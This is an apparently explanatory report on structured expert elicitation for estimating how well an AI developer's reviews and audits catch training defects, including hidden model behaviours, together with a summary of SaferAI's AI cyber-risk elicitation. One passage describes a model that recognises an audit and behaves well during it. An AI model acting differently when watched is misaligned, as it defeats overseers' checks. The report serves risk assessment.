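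Calibration usually decides how experts rank because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. The information scores of the 322 experts ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. Putting calibration first seems right for safety decisions, since a precise but wrong estimate of one check's effectiveness could lead a developer to skip another check it needs.

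### Choosing calibration questions

Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions that ask experts to predict something in the same field as the real questions. They consider past facts from the same field or predictions from a neighbouring field reasonable substitutes, and past facts from a neighbouring field a last resort.

A finished internal audit whose results only the auditors have seen is a nearly ideal source of questions for testing experts' calibration. It covers the developer's own defects, the experts can't answer from memory, and the organisers can score the estimates the same day. The auditors can't take part. Defect counts from past releases are easier to collect, but the developer's engineers may remember them. They would then score well because of their memory rather than their judgement of uncertainty, while an outside forecaster would have to estimate.

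Experts cannot answer questions about the results of upcoming evaluations from memory. However, these results usually show how often a model completes a task or misbehaves, so an expert could predict them well and still know little about how often a review misses a faulty environment. Audit results and past defect counts are also limited, because they include only the defects that somebody found. To test estimates of detection directly, the organisers could ask experts how many of 20 planted defects a review will find.

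Hanea and Nane want calibration questions to take exactly the same form as the real ones, because they see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how strongly quantities depend on one another. An expert who does well on defect counts has therefore not shown that she can judge whether two checks miss the same defects.

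Very small counts cause a problem for Cooke's method. Suppose an expert's best guess is that one dataset in the next release will cause a hidden behaviour. The only lower whole number is zero, but if she gives zero as her 5% quantile, she implies a 5% chance of a negative number. For defects this rare, it makes more sense to ask for the probability of at least one and score the answers with the Brier score.

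Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are up to 35 real questions and at least a day to answer them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that there should probably be more than ten, but warns that each extra question takes up experts' time. At five minutes each, 15 questions would take 75 minutes.

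The questions should not all depend on the same cause. If ten of them concern environments from one unusually careless supplier, even well-calibrated experts may underestimate all ten counts. Their calibration scores will then be far too low, because the formula treats the ten errors as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a preprint, reports simulations with strongly related questions in which up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the conclusions about individual experts depend on how the relationship between questions is modelled. An AI developer can reduce the problem by choosing questions about different releases, checks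 and kinds of defect.

### Rare and severe defects

Developers most want to know about defects that are rare and severe, but calibration questions must concern events common enough to count. An expert whose intervals are too narrow for ordinary grading faults will probably not do better for a hidden dangerous behaviour, so a poor score is a good reason to doubt their estimates of severe defects. A good score is much weaker evidence that those estimates are reliable, because the expert may have learned about grading faults from years of corrections, and nobody has had the same practice with severe defects.

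It is hardly possible to test experts' calibration on rare defects directly. If a defect occurs in 1% of releases, an expert who correctly says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says it can never happen gets 0.01. The difference is far too small to notice, although the mistake could be disastrous. Tracking more releases helps only slowly. If an expert estimates a 1% chance per release and the true chance is 3%, there is still a 22% chance that 50 releases will pass without the defect. At five releases a year, collecting that record would take ten years, and it would be informative only if staff would have noticed the defect.

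This is another reason to ask about faults and their consequences separately. Experts can show how well calibrated they are on how often grading faults get through the review, but their estimate of how often such a fault leads to severe harm remains untested. The developer should record the harm estimate separately so that people don't trust it just because the same experts scored well on the faults.

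### Does training help?

Feedback makes experts less overconfident, but only slowly. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe an experiment in which 12 software professionals gave 90% intervals for the effort that 30 past maintenance tasks had required, and learned the true figure after each one. Their intervals contained the true figure 64% of the time for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. In another experiment, student programmers gave 98% intervals that contained the true figure about 60% of the time, and training raised this only to about 70%.

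Developers in real projects seldom get such quick and clear feedback, and even that may not be enough to improve their calibration. Gruschke and Jørgensen had five students and ten professionals estimate a series of small programming tasks and told them the actual effort as soon as they finished each one. Most were overconfident at first and remained so. Those who improved had used an explicit strategy to judge their uncertainty instead of relying on intuition, although some who used a strategy did not improve.

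Jørgensen and Moløkken found that reminding experts of past errors made their minimum estimates more realistic, but not their maximums. They asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the effort for a web project. Nine of the teams first recalled how far similar projects had missed their estimates. These teams' average minimum was 88% of their best estimate, compared with 71% for the other teams. The higher minimum fits the fact that projects rarely take less time than planned. But their average maximum was 146%, almost the same as the other teams' 150%. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice as long as estimated, and still gave a maximum of only 120%.

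The organisers of a defect elicitation should therefore compare each expert's upper limit with past results themselves, and ask for an explanation if the limit is lower. They can also give experts more practice by asking for predictions about smaller units of work. An engineer who predicts the number of faults in each weekly batch of environments can check 30 predictions against the results in about seven months. With one prediction per release and five releases a year, that would take six years.

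### Forecasters and specialists

If training has only a modest effect, a developer might prefer people who are already good at forecasting. *Superforecasters* are generalists with outstanding records at predicting events. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, reports that they lead on ForecastBench, but that ranking compares them with language models, not specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares superforecasters with experts more directly. In November and December 2025, the institute surveyed both groups on how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on older problems, from the third quarter of 2025. The institute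 concluded in 2026 that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin.

This result alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated expert should see half of all outcomes exceed her median. The problem set was also small. According to a comment published with the institute's post, it had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert's forecast of 14% amounted to about two. But in earlier work by the institute, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. These four errors probably share a cause, the fast general improvement of AI models, so, as with Calleo's related questions, they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent errors would be.

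The survey also does not suggest that superforecasters would have done better. Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. On questions where nearly everyone expected too little progress, the experts would therefore have been slightly closer to the truth.

Adjusting defect estimates by the same amount, or even in the same direction, would be a mistake. Benchmark scores have risen as companies built better models, but the number of defects in a release also depends on how carefully the company works. Experts who underestimate capabilities may underestimate how many faulty environments a model will learn to exploit, but they may also underestimate how many faults an AI reviewer will catch, which would make their estimate of remaining defects too high. Experts can look up a benchmark score a few months after predicting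 it, while the defects that a check misses may never be discovered, so errors in estimating them could be larger and last longer.

Adding more AI specialists to a panel will not correct an error they all share. Forecasters and safety engineers might make different errors, but the survey gives little reason to assume so. A developer could test this by describing its process to all three groups and asking them the same calibration questions about defects.

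## Running the elicitation and combining the answers

Experts who confer before they answer can share useful knowledge, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to keep the benefit and avoid the harm. Each expert answers alone, discusses everyone's anonymous answers with the group, then answers alone again. The organisers combine the second answers with a formula, so the experts never have to agree.

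### One session from start to finish

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a session in which 76 participants predicted 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the air temperature on one island and the density of coral-eating starfish. Monitoring programmes measured 13 of them later that year. The session took five weeks and ran by email after an opening conference call. An AI developer could follow the same steps to estimate how many faulty training environments its review catches.

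The organisers first send the experts a briefing pack. The AI developer's pack would contain the map of its process, the definition of a serious grading fault, a description of the review and the exact questions. It could also include defect counts from several past releases. The reef organisers gave past data only where it was public and helped to clarify a question, because they worried about anchoring.

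The experts then investigate by looking for evidence and asking about anything unclear. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a workshop on an oyster parasite where 18 experts began by discussing the wording of the questions and whether the calibration questions were fair. Two specialists who had helped write the calibration questions did not join the panel.

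Next, each expert makes a private estimate by answering four questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, put them in this order:

1. What is the lowest value that is realistically plausible?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Starting with the extremes makes an expert less likely to anchor on her best guess. Choosing her own level of confidence also seems to help. Earlier research found that experts were less overconfident with this format than when they had to give values for fixed probabilities, such as 5% and 95%.

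Suppose an engineer thinks that, of 100 faulty environments that reach the review, staff will repair or withdraw at least 45 and at most 75. Her best estimate is 60, and she is 70% confident in the range. Other experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organisers convert all the ranges to the same level before comparing them. For a 90% interval, the reef study's method gives:

Lower limit = 60 − (60 − 45) × 90/70 ≈ 41

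Upper limit = 60 + (75 − 60) × 90/70 ≈ 79

This conversion is good enough for a chart, but it can make the interval too narrow for a risk calculation. If the engineer's uncertainty follows a bell curve, her 90% interval should run from 36 to 84. The organisers should therefore show her the converted limits and let her change them. In this example, she settles on 40 to 80.

The reef organisers divided the participants into groups of nine or ten and sent each group a chart of its members' anonymous estimates. During the ten-day discussion, participants sent comments to a facilitator, who passed them on daily and asked people with especially high or low estimates to explain their reasoning.

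One question asked for the average number of starfish that a survey would count in a two-minute tow. A participant who had entered 60 recognised this as an error and changed it to 0.6. Another had misjudged the reef's location and lowered their best guess to 4. The true figure was 0.14, so the second participant's guess was still nearly 30 times too high. Two of the 14 questions also proved ambiguous in the first round, and the facilitator reworded them.

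Finally, the participants revised their estimates in private. Of the 58 who took part in this round, 45 changed at least one answer. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. These results are good evidence for the procedure because the organisers could compare the estimates with later measurements. They don't show that experts would do as well at estimating defects that a check misses, which monitoring programmes do not count.

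### Delphi, SHELF and group pressure

The RAND project developed the Delphi method after the Second World War to forecast the effects of new technology. RAND's researchers worried that loud personalities would sway a meeting, that junior members would be afraid to contradict senior ones and that people would defend an opinion once they had voiced it. In classic Delphi, experts therefore answer questionnaires without meeting, then revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses. Wideband Delphi, which Barry Boehm applied to software costs, adds a discussion between rounds.

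The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also starts with private estimates and a discussion. A facilitator then helps the experts agree on a single distribution by asking what an impartial, rational observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts' own opinions can still differ.

| Procedure | Discussion | Final answer | Protection against group pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
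| Classic Delphi | None | Summary of the last round of answers | Anonymous answers and no meeting |
| Wideband Delphi | Between rounds | Summary of the last round of answers | Anonymous answers |
| IDEA | Between two rounds | Formula applied to the second answers | Anonymous answers and no need to agree |
| SHELF | After private estimates | Distribution that the group agrees on | Private first answers and a skilled facilitator |

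The evidence on whether discussion improves estimates is mixed. *Convergence of Expert Opinion via the Wideband Delphi Method* (Valerdi, 2011) cites experiments at RAND in which discussion groups were less accurate than the median of separate estimates. But Boehm found that discussion made cost estimates more accurate, and some later studies of software projects had similar results. Perhaps discussion helps when people can revise their estimates in private afterwards, though these studies don't settle the question.

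SHELF gives the most weight to the exchange of arguments, but it puts experts under the most pressure because they must settle on an answer in front of each other. That could be a serious problem if the panel includes both the head of auditing and people who report to her. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. IDEA therefore seems safer for a developer's own staff. SHELF may suit a small panel of independent experts with a facilitator who can draw out the quieter ones.

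### Agreement is not accuracy

Valerdi tested whether three rounds of Wideband Delphi bring experts' estimates closer together. Forty participants, mostly from aerospace and defence companies, estimated how strongly 14 factors affect the cost of a systems engineering project. Valerdi measured their disagreement with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

Between the first and third rounds, disagreement fell for eight factors, stayed about the same for three and rose for three. It fell from 0.27 to 0.07 for the number of levels in a design and rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for tool support. The second round had hardly changed any of the figures, so Valerdi concluded that two rounds were not enough for questions of this type.

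The test could not show whether the estimates became more accurate, because there were no true values to compare them with. The participants also saw a default value at the start of each round, and some may have moved towards it just because it was there.

A group's estimates can easily become less accurate as they converge. Suppose five engineers estimate that a review catches 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 of 100 faults. The person who designed the review then speaks confidently in its favour, and the engineers revise their estimates to 75, 78, 80, 82 and 85. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.33 to 0.04. But if the review catches 50 faults, the error in the group's average has grown from 10 to 30.

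Estimates also tend to converge when experts aren't asked to agree. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes an IDEA study of how African plants and animals respond to different land uses. In the second round, the standard error fell for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. The organisers wanted the discussion to remove misunderstandings but leave real disagreements. Clearing up misunderstandings is a better reason for convergence than pressure to agree, but we can't tell from the fall in standard error alone which one caused it.

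A developer should decide in advance how many rounds of estimates to run, instead of continuing until the experts agree. It should also ask anyone who changes an estimate to say why. If most of the panel moves towards the same number and nobody can cite new evidence, the first estimates may be better.

### Fitting a distribution to three values

The barrier model needs a full distribution for each input, but each expert has given only a range and a best estimate. Hemming and colleagues treat the lowest value as the 5% quantile, the best estimate as the median and the highest value as the 95% quantile. The organisers should tell the experts how their answers will be interpreted, because an expert might otherwise give the most likely value as the best estimate, and the most likely value can differ from the median.

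A *beta distribution* is a natural choice for a detection probability because it only allows values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). The engineer's best estimate for the review is 0.6, with limits of 0.4 and 0.8. Any a and b in the ratio of 3 to 2 give a mean of 0.6, and larger numbers make the distribution narrower. The organisers can increase them until about 5% of the probability lies outside each limit:

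| a | b | Chance of a value below 0.4 | Chance of a value above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 6 | 6% | 4% |
| 18 | 12 | 1% | 1% |

The second row fits well, and its median is almost exactly 0.6 too. It gives the engineer's opinion roughly the same weight as a record of 15 faults, nine of which the review caught. If she thinks her opinion deserves much less weight than that, her interval is too narrow.

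An introduction rate can't be negative but has no fixed upper limit, so a *gamma distribution* is more suitable. Its mean is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose an expert thinks that an average of two datasets per release will cause hidden behaviour, with limits of 0.5 and 5. The upper limit is ten times the lower, and in a gamma distribution this ratio depends only on the shape. Shapes of 2 and 3 give ratios of 13.3 and 7.7, while 2.5 gives 9.7, which is close enough. With a scale of 0.9, the three quantiles are 0.52, 1.96 and 4.98.

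The mean of this distribution is 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25, which is higher than the expert's best estimate of 2 because high values are further from the median than low ones. Using only best estimates would therefore understate the expected number of defects by about a tenth.

A distribution with two parameters cannot always match an expert's three values. If an engineer gives a best estimate of three defects and limits of one and ten, the gamma distribution that fits her limits has a median of 3.9. The organisers should show her the fitted curve and ask whether she accepts it. If she insists on a best estimate of three, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, will fit much better.

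The organisers must also make clear whether they want a count for the next release or an average over many releases like it. An expert who predicts the number of faulty environments in the next release will widen her interval to allow for chance variation. If the simulation then adds Poisson variation, it counts the same uncertainty twice. The organisers can avoid this by asking for the average. If they already have a prediction of the count, subtracting its mean from its variance gives roughly the variance of the average. For a prediction of 20 faults with a standard deviation of 7, this is 49 − 20 = 29, a standard deviation of about 5.4.

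### Combining probabilities

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an audit finds a certain defect at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.60. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. The odds are 9, 1.5 and 0.43, and the cube root of their product is about 1.80. This is a probability of 1.80/2.80, or 0.64.

The choice matters much more when most experts think something is very unlikely. If two experts put the chance of a severe defect at 1% and a third puts it at 50%, the mean is 17%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 4.5%. The third expert may have seen something the others missed, or may be wrong. An expert who answers 0% causes a worse problem, because the geometric mean is then zero whatever the others say. Analysts avoid this by replacing 0% with a small positive number, but the result then depends on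 the number they choose.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many such formulas on three sets of predictions, mostly about world events and whether scientific findings would replicate. Most formulas did better than the simple mean or the median, but they had very similar accuracy and calibration. Averaging the logarithms of the odds had also beaten other standard methods in earlier studies.

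One formula that Hanea and colleagues tested takes the mean and moves it further from 50%. It does this because well-calibrated experts often have different evidence, and their average can be less confident than their combined evidence justifies. For the replication data, the formula turns 60% into 77%, but it would also turn a 10% chance of a hidden behaviour into 0.01%. They chose the size of the adjustment to suit findings whose replication results they already knew. AI developers have no such results for severe defects, so they should not use this formula.

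The simple mean seems best for rare and severe defects, because one expert's warning still visibly changes the result. The developer can also report the geometric mean of the odds. If the two are far apart, staff should read the reasons behind the most extreme answers before relying on either.

Combining whole distributions involves a similar choice. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for a detection probability is 0.2 to 0.4 and another's is 0.7 to 0.9. Averaging the limits gives 0.45 to 0.65, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, with most of the probability near the two ends, which fairly represents the disagreement.

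The evidence also favours averaging the distributions. When Hemming and colleagues tried both methods on the reef data, 90% intervals from averaged distributions typically contained 85% of the true values, compared with 77% for averaged limits. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged limits failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

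### Giving better experts more weight

Cooke's Classical Model would give experts with combined scores of 0.015 and 0.30, as in the earlier example, about 5% and 95% of the weight. If the first expert expects a check to find 90% of defects and the second expects 50%, the combined estimate is 70% with equal weights and 52% with performance weights.

The usual version also ignores experts whose calibration scores fall below a minimum, which is chosen to give the best combined result on the calibration questions. This can leave very few people. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the combination scored the same as the best single expert, apparently because that person received all the weight. A developer might find it hard to defend a release decision that depended on one engineer's answers, especially if her weight was based on ten calibration questions.

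There is a good case for some kind of selection among experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. But it is harder to show that weighting experts by their performance on one set of questions improves the answers to another.

Colson and Cooke first scored the combinations on the same calibration questions that had determined the weights, which made the test easy for performance weights to pass. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. For a harder test, they calculated the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result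 at least this strong would have a probability of about 0.001.

The typical advantage of performance weights was much smaller in the harder test, where their combined score was 1.44 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 3.36 times in the easy test. This smaller advantage came from narrower distributions. Information scores were about twice as high as with equal weights, but calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands between experts. The loss still matters to a developer that would rather have a wide interval than one that misses the true value.

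Earlier checks by other researchers gave weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen, who first raised the question, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers removed one calibration question at a time and used the rest to predict it.

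Cooke argues that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights. In Cooke's example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. If half of the tosses are heads, both experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. When the analyst removes one toss that came up tails, the remaining record has more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails, which is the correct prediction for the removed toss, then falls to 32%. Removing a toss that came up heads lowers the probability of heads in the same way.

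The objection is sound, and it explains at least part of the disagreement. Colson and Cooke's test also has limits. With ten calibration questions, each result depends on only two withheld questions, and Cooke invented the method he was testing. But when Colson and Cooke used a different index and added 40 older studies, performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies, which would be very unlikely by chance.

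Even if performance weights are better on average, they can make a particular study worse. In four of the 33 studies, performance weights scored below equal weights no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them. They helped more when the best expert was well calibrated. Hemming and colleagues also found only a modest benefit in the reef data, where performance weights mostly narrowed the distributions. They concluded that improvement is not guaranteed.

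Almost all of this evidence comes from estimates of quantities. Hanea and colleagues note that it does not cover the probabilities of single events, which need many more calibration questions for a reliable score. The developer therefore has little basis for using performance weights on questions such as whether a model has a certain hidden behaviour. For introduction rates and detection probabilities, it could calculate the result with both kinds of weights and use equal weights unless the performance weights also do better on withheld questions. If the two results differ greatly, it should find out which experts cause the difference.

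### Run the model before averaging

The organisers could average the experts' answers for each check and put the averages into the barrier model, or run the model separately for each expert and average the outputs. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose Expert A thinks each of three checks finds 90% of the defects that reach it, and Expert B thinks each finds 50%.

| Method | Share of defects that all three checks miss |
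|---|---|
| Expert A's answers | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% |
| Expert B's answers | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |
| Average the two results | 6.3% |
| Average the detection probabilities first, giving 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% |

Starting from 20 defects, averaging first predicts 0.54 residual defects, and averaging last predicts 1.26. The lower figure is misleading because averaging first treats the experts' opinions about the three checks as unrelated. If Expert B is right about the first check, she is probably also right that the others are weak.

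Averaging first can also make the result too high. Suppose Expert A rates the effectiveness of two checks at 0.9 and 0.5, and Expert B rates them at 0.5 and 0.9. Both sets of ratings imply that 5% of defects will escape. Averaging first gives each check 0.7, so the model predicts that 9% will escape.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the organisers can keep each expert's answers together by choosing one expert at random for each run and drawing every input from that person's distributions. Each expert's chance of being chosen is proportional to their weight, whether the weights are equal or based on performance.

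This is possible only if every expert answers every question. If the auditors judge only the audit and the reviewers judge only the review, the organisers first have to combine the answers for each check. They should then ask the experts whether bad news about one check would make them more pessimistic about the others. If it would, the organisers should test how much this changes the result.

### Recording reasons and disagreement

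For each answer, the organisers should record the first and second estimates, the main evidence, the reason for any change and what finding would change the expert's mind. They should also note the date and the version of the check. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether a poor estimate came from bad judgement or from a change in the process.

Hanea and colleagues tried weighting experts by the reasons they gave. In a preliminary analysis of the replication data, participants who gave more distinct reasons made more accurate predictions on average. A developer should not adopt such weights yet, because experts who knew about them could raise their weight by listing more reasons. The developer should still follow up with any expert who gives an answer without reasons.

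Experts who disagree with the group should write their own explanations, since a facilitator's summary may soften their objections. Participants in the reef study used code names, and a developer could assign them too so that junior staff can object without risk. Someone outside the release team would keep the list matching code names to real names, which the organisers need for calibration scores.

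The organisers should find out why experts disagree before combining their answers. If two experts understood the question differently, the organisers should reword it and ask again. If the experts have different theories of how a check works, an average may hide what the developer most needs to know. For example, one expert may think auditors will find a hidden behaviour because it leaves traces in the training data, while another thinks the model will recognise the audit and behave well. An experiment could settle this disagreement even if more discussion would not.

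Separate figures are also better when the decision depends on which expert is right. With 20 defects and the Poisson assumption, Expert A's answers imply a 2% chance that at least one defect remains after the three checks, and Expert B's imply a 92% chance. Neither expert believes the average, 47%. A manager who sees both figures and the reasons for them might plant some defects to measure how many the existing checks catch before ordering a fourth check.

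## Trials on AI risk with human experts and language models

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a trial of expert elicitation on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Nine security experts, and a language model playing five more experts, estimated how AI changes the damage that attackers cause. The trial did not cover how often developers introduce defects or how often their checks find them. But a developer that elicits those estimates would face many of the same difficulties, because its experts would also have to answer dozens of questions about AI with little data.

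### From attack scenarios to annual damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes SaferAI's six-step method. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate each factor for a world without AI. They then choose measurements of AI ability, ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of ability, and combine the answers.

SaferAI classified cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. It kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The damage in each scenario depends on four factors:

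Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Analysts calculate the chance of success itself by multiplying the chances of completing each step of the attack, assuming the attacker has completed the step before. The barrier model uses the same multiplication for a defect that has to get past several checks.

Small changes in several factors can have a large combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 attackers each make 10 attempts per year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million per year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 300, the attempts per attacker to 15, the chance of success to 8%, and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to $432 million per year, although no factor has doubled.

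SaferAI based its estimates for a world without AI on figures from government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, SaferAI sent one of them 12 probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. SaferAI concluded that the process worked as planned, but this is weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

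### Fifty estimates per expert

The human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the one in which moderately skilled attackers break into a small company and demand a ransom. SaferAI approached 43 security experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. The other 34 might have given different answers.

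SaferAI used tasks from two benchmarks to describe AI ability to the experts. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI combined four rankings by a language model and asked a security expert to check part of the result. SaferAI then chose five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard.

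For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, but would usually fail at harder ones. They then estimated one factor, such as the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware. SaferAI encouraged them to consider the model's other likely abilities as well as the skills the task requires.

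With questions of this form, analysts don't have to consult the experts again when a company releases a new AI model. They can find the hardest task the model solves and look up the experts' estimates for that level. A developer could similarly ask how many faulty environments a review would catch if staff spent 15 minutes, one hour or four hours on each. It could still use the answers after changing the time allowed.

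Each of the scenario's ten factors had five tasks, so every expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The experts followed the IDEA procedure, with superforecasters leading the discussion, and then revised all their answers. This took weeks of part-time work, even though SaferAI had left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

The analysts fitted a beta distribution to each probability. For numbers of attackers and amounts of damage, they used a *PERT distribution*, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If the most likely value is m, its mean is:

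Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's answers lead to a lowest value of 100 attackers, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 900, the mean is 300, or 50% above the most likely value. SaferAI treated each best guess as the most likely value, but Hemming and colleagues treat it as the median, so the same answers can produce different curves.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation drew every factor from one randomly chosen expert, which kept that expert's answers together. However, the model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often. SaferAI thinks the experts' ranges probably give too little weight to rare but enormous losses, and recommends modelling those separately.

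### Mistakes and disagreements

One expert estimated a factor at a third of the baseline value that SaferAI had supplied, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective. SaferAI suspects that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks, which would mean that an AI model that solves the hardest task is no more useful to attackers than one that solves only the easiest. Either answer could also be deliberate, for instance if an expert thinks that a factor depends on the victims' wealth and not on AI. Software can easily flag both patterns after the first round, so that the organisers can ask the expert whether they meant it.

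In the cyber study, SaferAI also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each answer, it measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean. It then calculated each expert's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if wider ranges always go with larger disagreements and 0 if there is no such tendency. The nine correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

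SaferAI reasons that an expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should doubt her own answer. Some of the nine experts apparently did this, but others hardly did. The group may be wrong, however, so a high correlation does not mean that an expert is well calibrated. The best expert may even have a low correlation if she knows something the others don't and is rightly confident in an unusual answer. The measure can also make experts look better than they are. Ranges and disagreements are both larger for dollar amounts than for probabilities, so pooling both kinds of answer would produce a positive correlation even if an expert had not thought about her colleagues. A developer could use this measure to choose which answers to discuss, but calibration questions are a better basis for weighting experts. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises and weighted all nine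 experts equally.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This pattern may partly reflect real uncertainty about more capable AI, but experts also have less room to disagree about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A panel on defects would likewise have more room to disagree about introduction rates, which have no upper limit, than about probabilities.

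### One language model playing five experts

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than nine people could provide. SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. One was a "Red Team Operator" who leads simulated attacks on large companies and strongly emphasizes stealth. Barrett and colleagues had used 50 expert profiles in earlier work on safety cases, but SaferAI used five, each more detailed, to save time and money.

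For each question, the model first analysed the benchmark task, including the steps needed to solve it and their difficulty. It then proposed a range, checked it for overconfidence or underconfidence, considered what its figures would mean in practice, and gave a final estimate with reasons. SaferAI used only one round, because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates. A second round helps people partly because they have different knowledge to share, but the five simulated specialists all had the same training, so they had little to learn from each other.

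In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The factors are multiplied together, so these differences compound. For example, halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success would cut the total to one eighth. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in places more than ten times as large.

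The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. SaferAI says this could reflect genuine agreement or five profiles that were too similar. A developer should not treat five profiles of one model as five independent opinions. The human experts were more uncertain about more capable AI, as one would expect for systems that did not exist yet, but the model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

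The language model sometimes contradicted itself by predicting that attackers would gain less from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that this AI model could solve the easier tasks too. SaferAI suggests that each task's relevance to the attack may have influenced the language model, or that SaferAI had ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts were more consistent, but this may not reflect better judgement, because they saw all the tasks at once and could easily keep their estimates in order.

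According to the simulated experts, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios but reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The model's explanation was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the reduction was partly an artifact of the method, because the model often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For example, a baseline that runs from 1 to 20, with a most likely value of 2, has a PERT mean of 4.8. If the model then raises the most likely value by 10%, to 2.2, to account for AI, but gives a range from 1.5 to 3, the mean falls to 2.2. The calculation shows a drop of more than half, although the estimate was meant to represent a small rise.

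Human experts could cause the same problem when they estimate how a new tool will change a review. The organisers can avoid this by asking them for the change itself, such as "10% more", and applying it to the whole baseline distribution. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

### Tests without a right answer

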